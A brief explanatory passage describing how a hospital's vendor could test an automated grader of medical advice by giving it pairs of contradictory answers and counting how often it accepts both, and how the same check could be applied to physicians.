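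The hospital's vendor could give its grader pairs of answers that cannot both be acceptable, such as "go to hospital tonight" and "this can wait until Monday" for the same patient with a headache. If the grader accepts both answers in 12 of 100 pairs, at least 12 of its 200 verdicts are wrong. The vendor could run the same test on its physicians, as long as no physician saw both answers in a pair close together.
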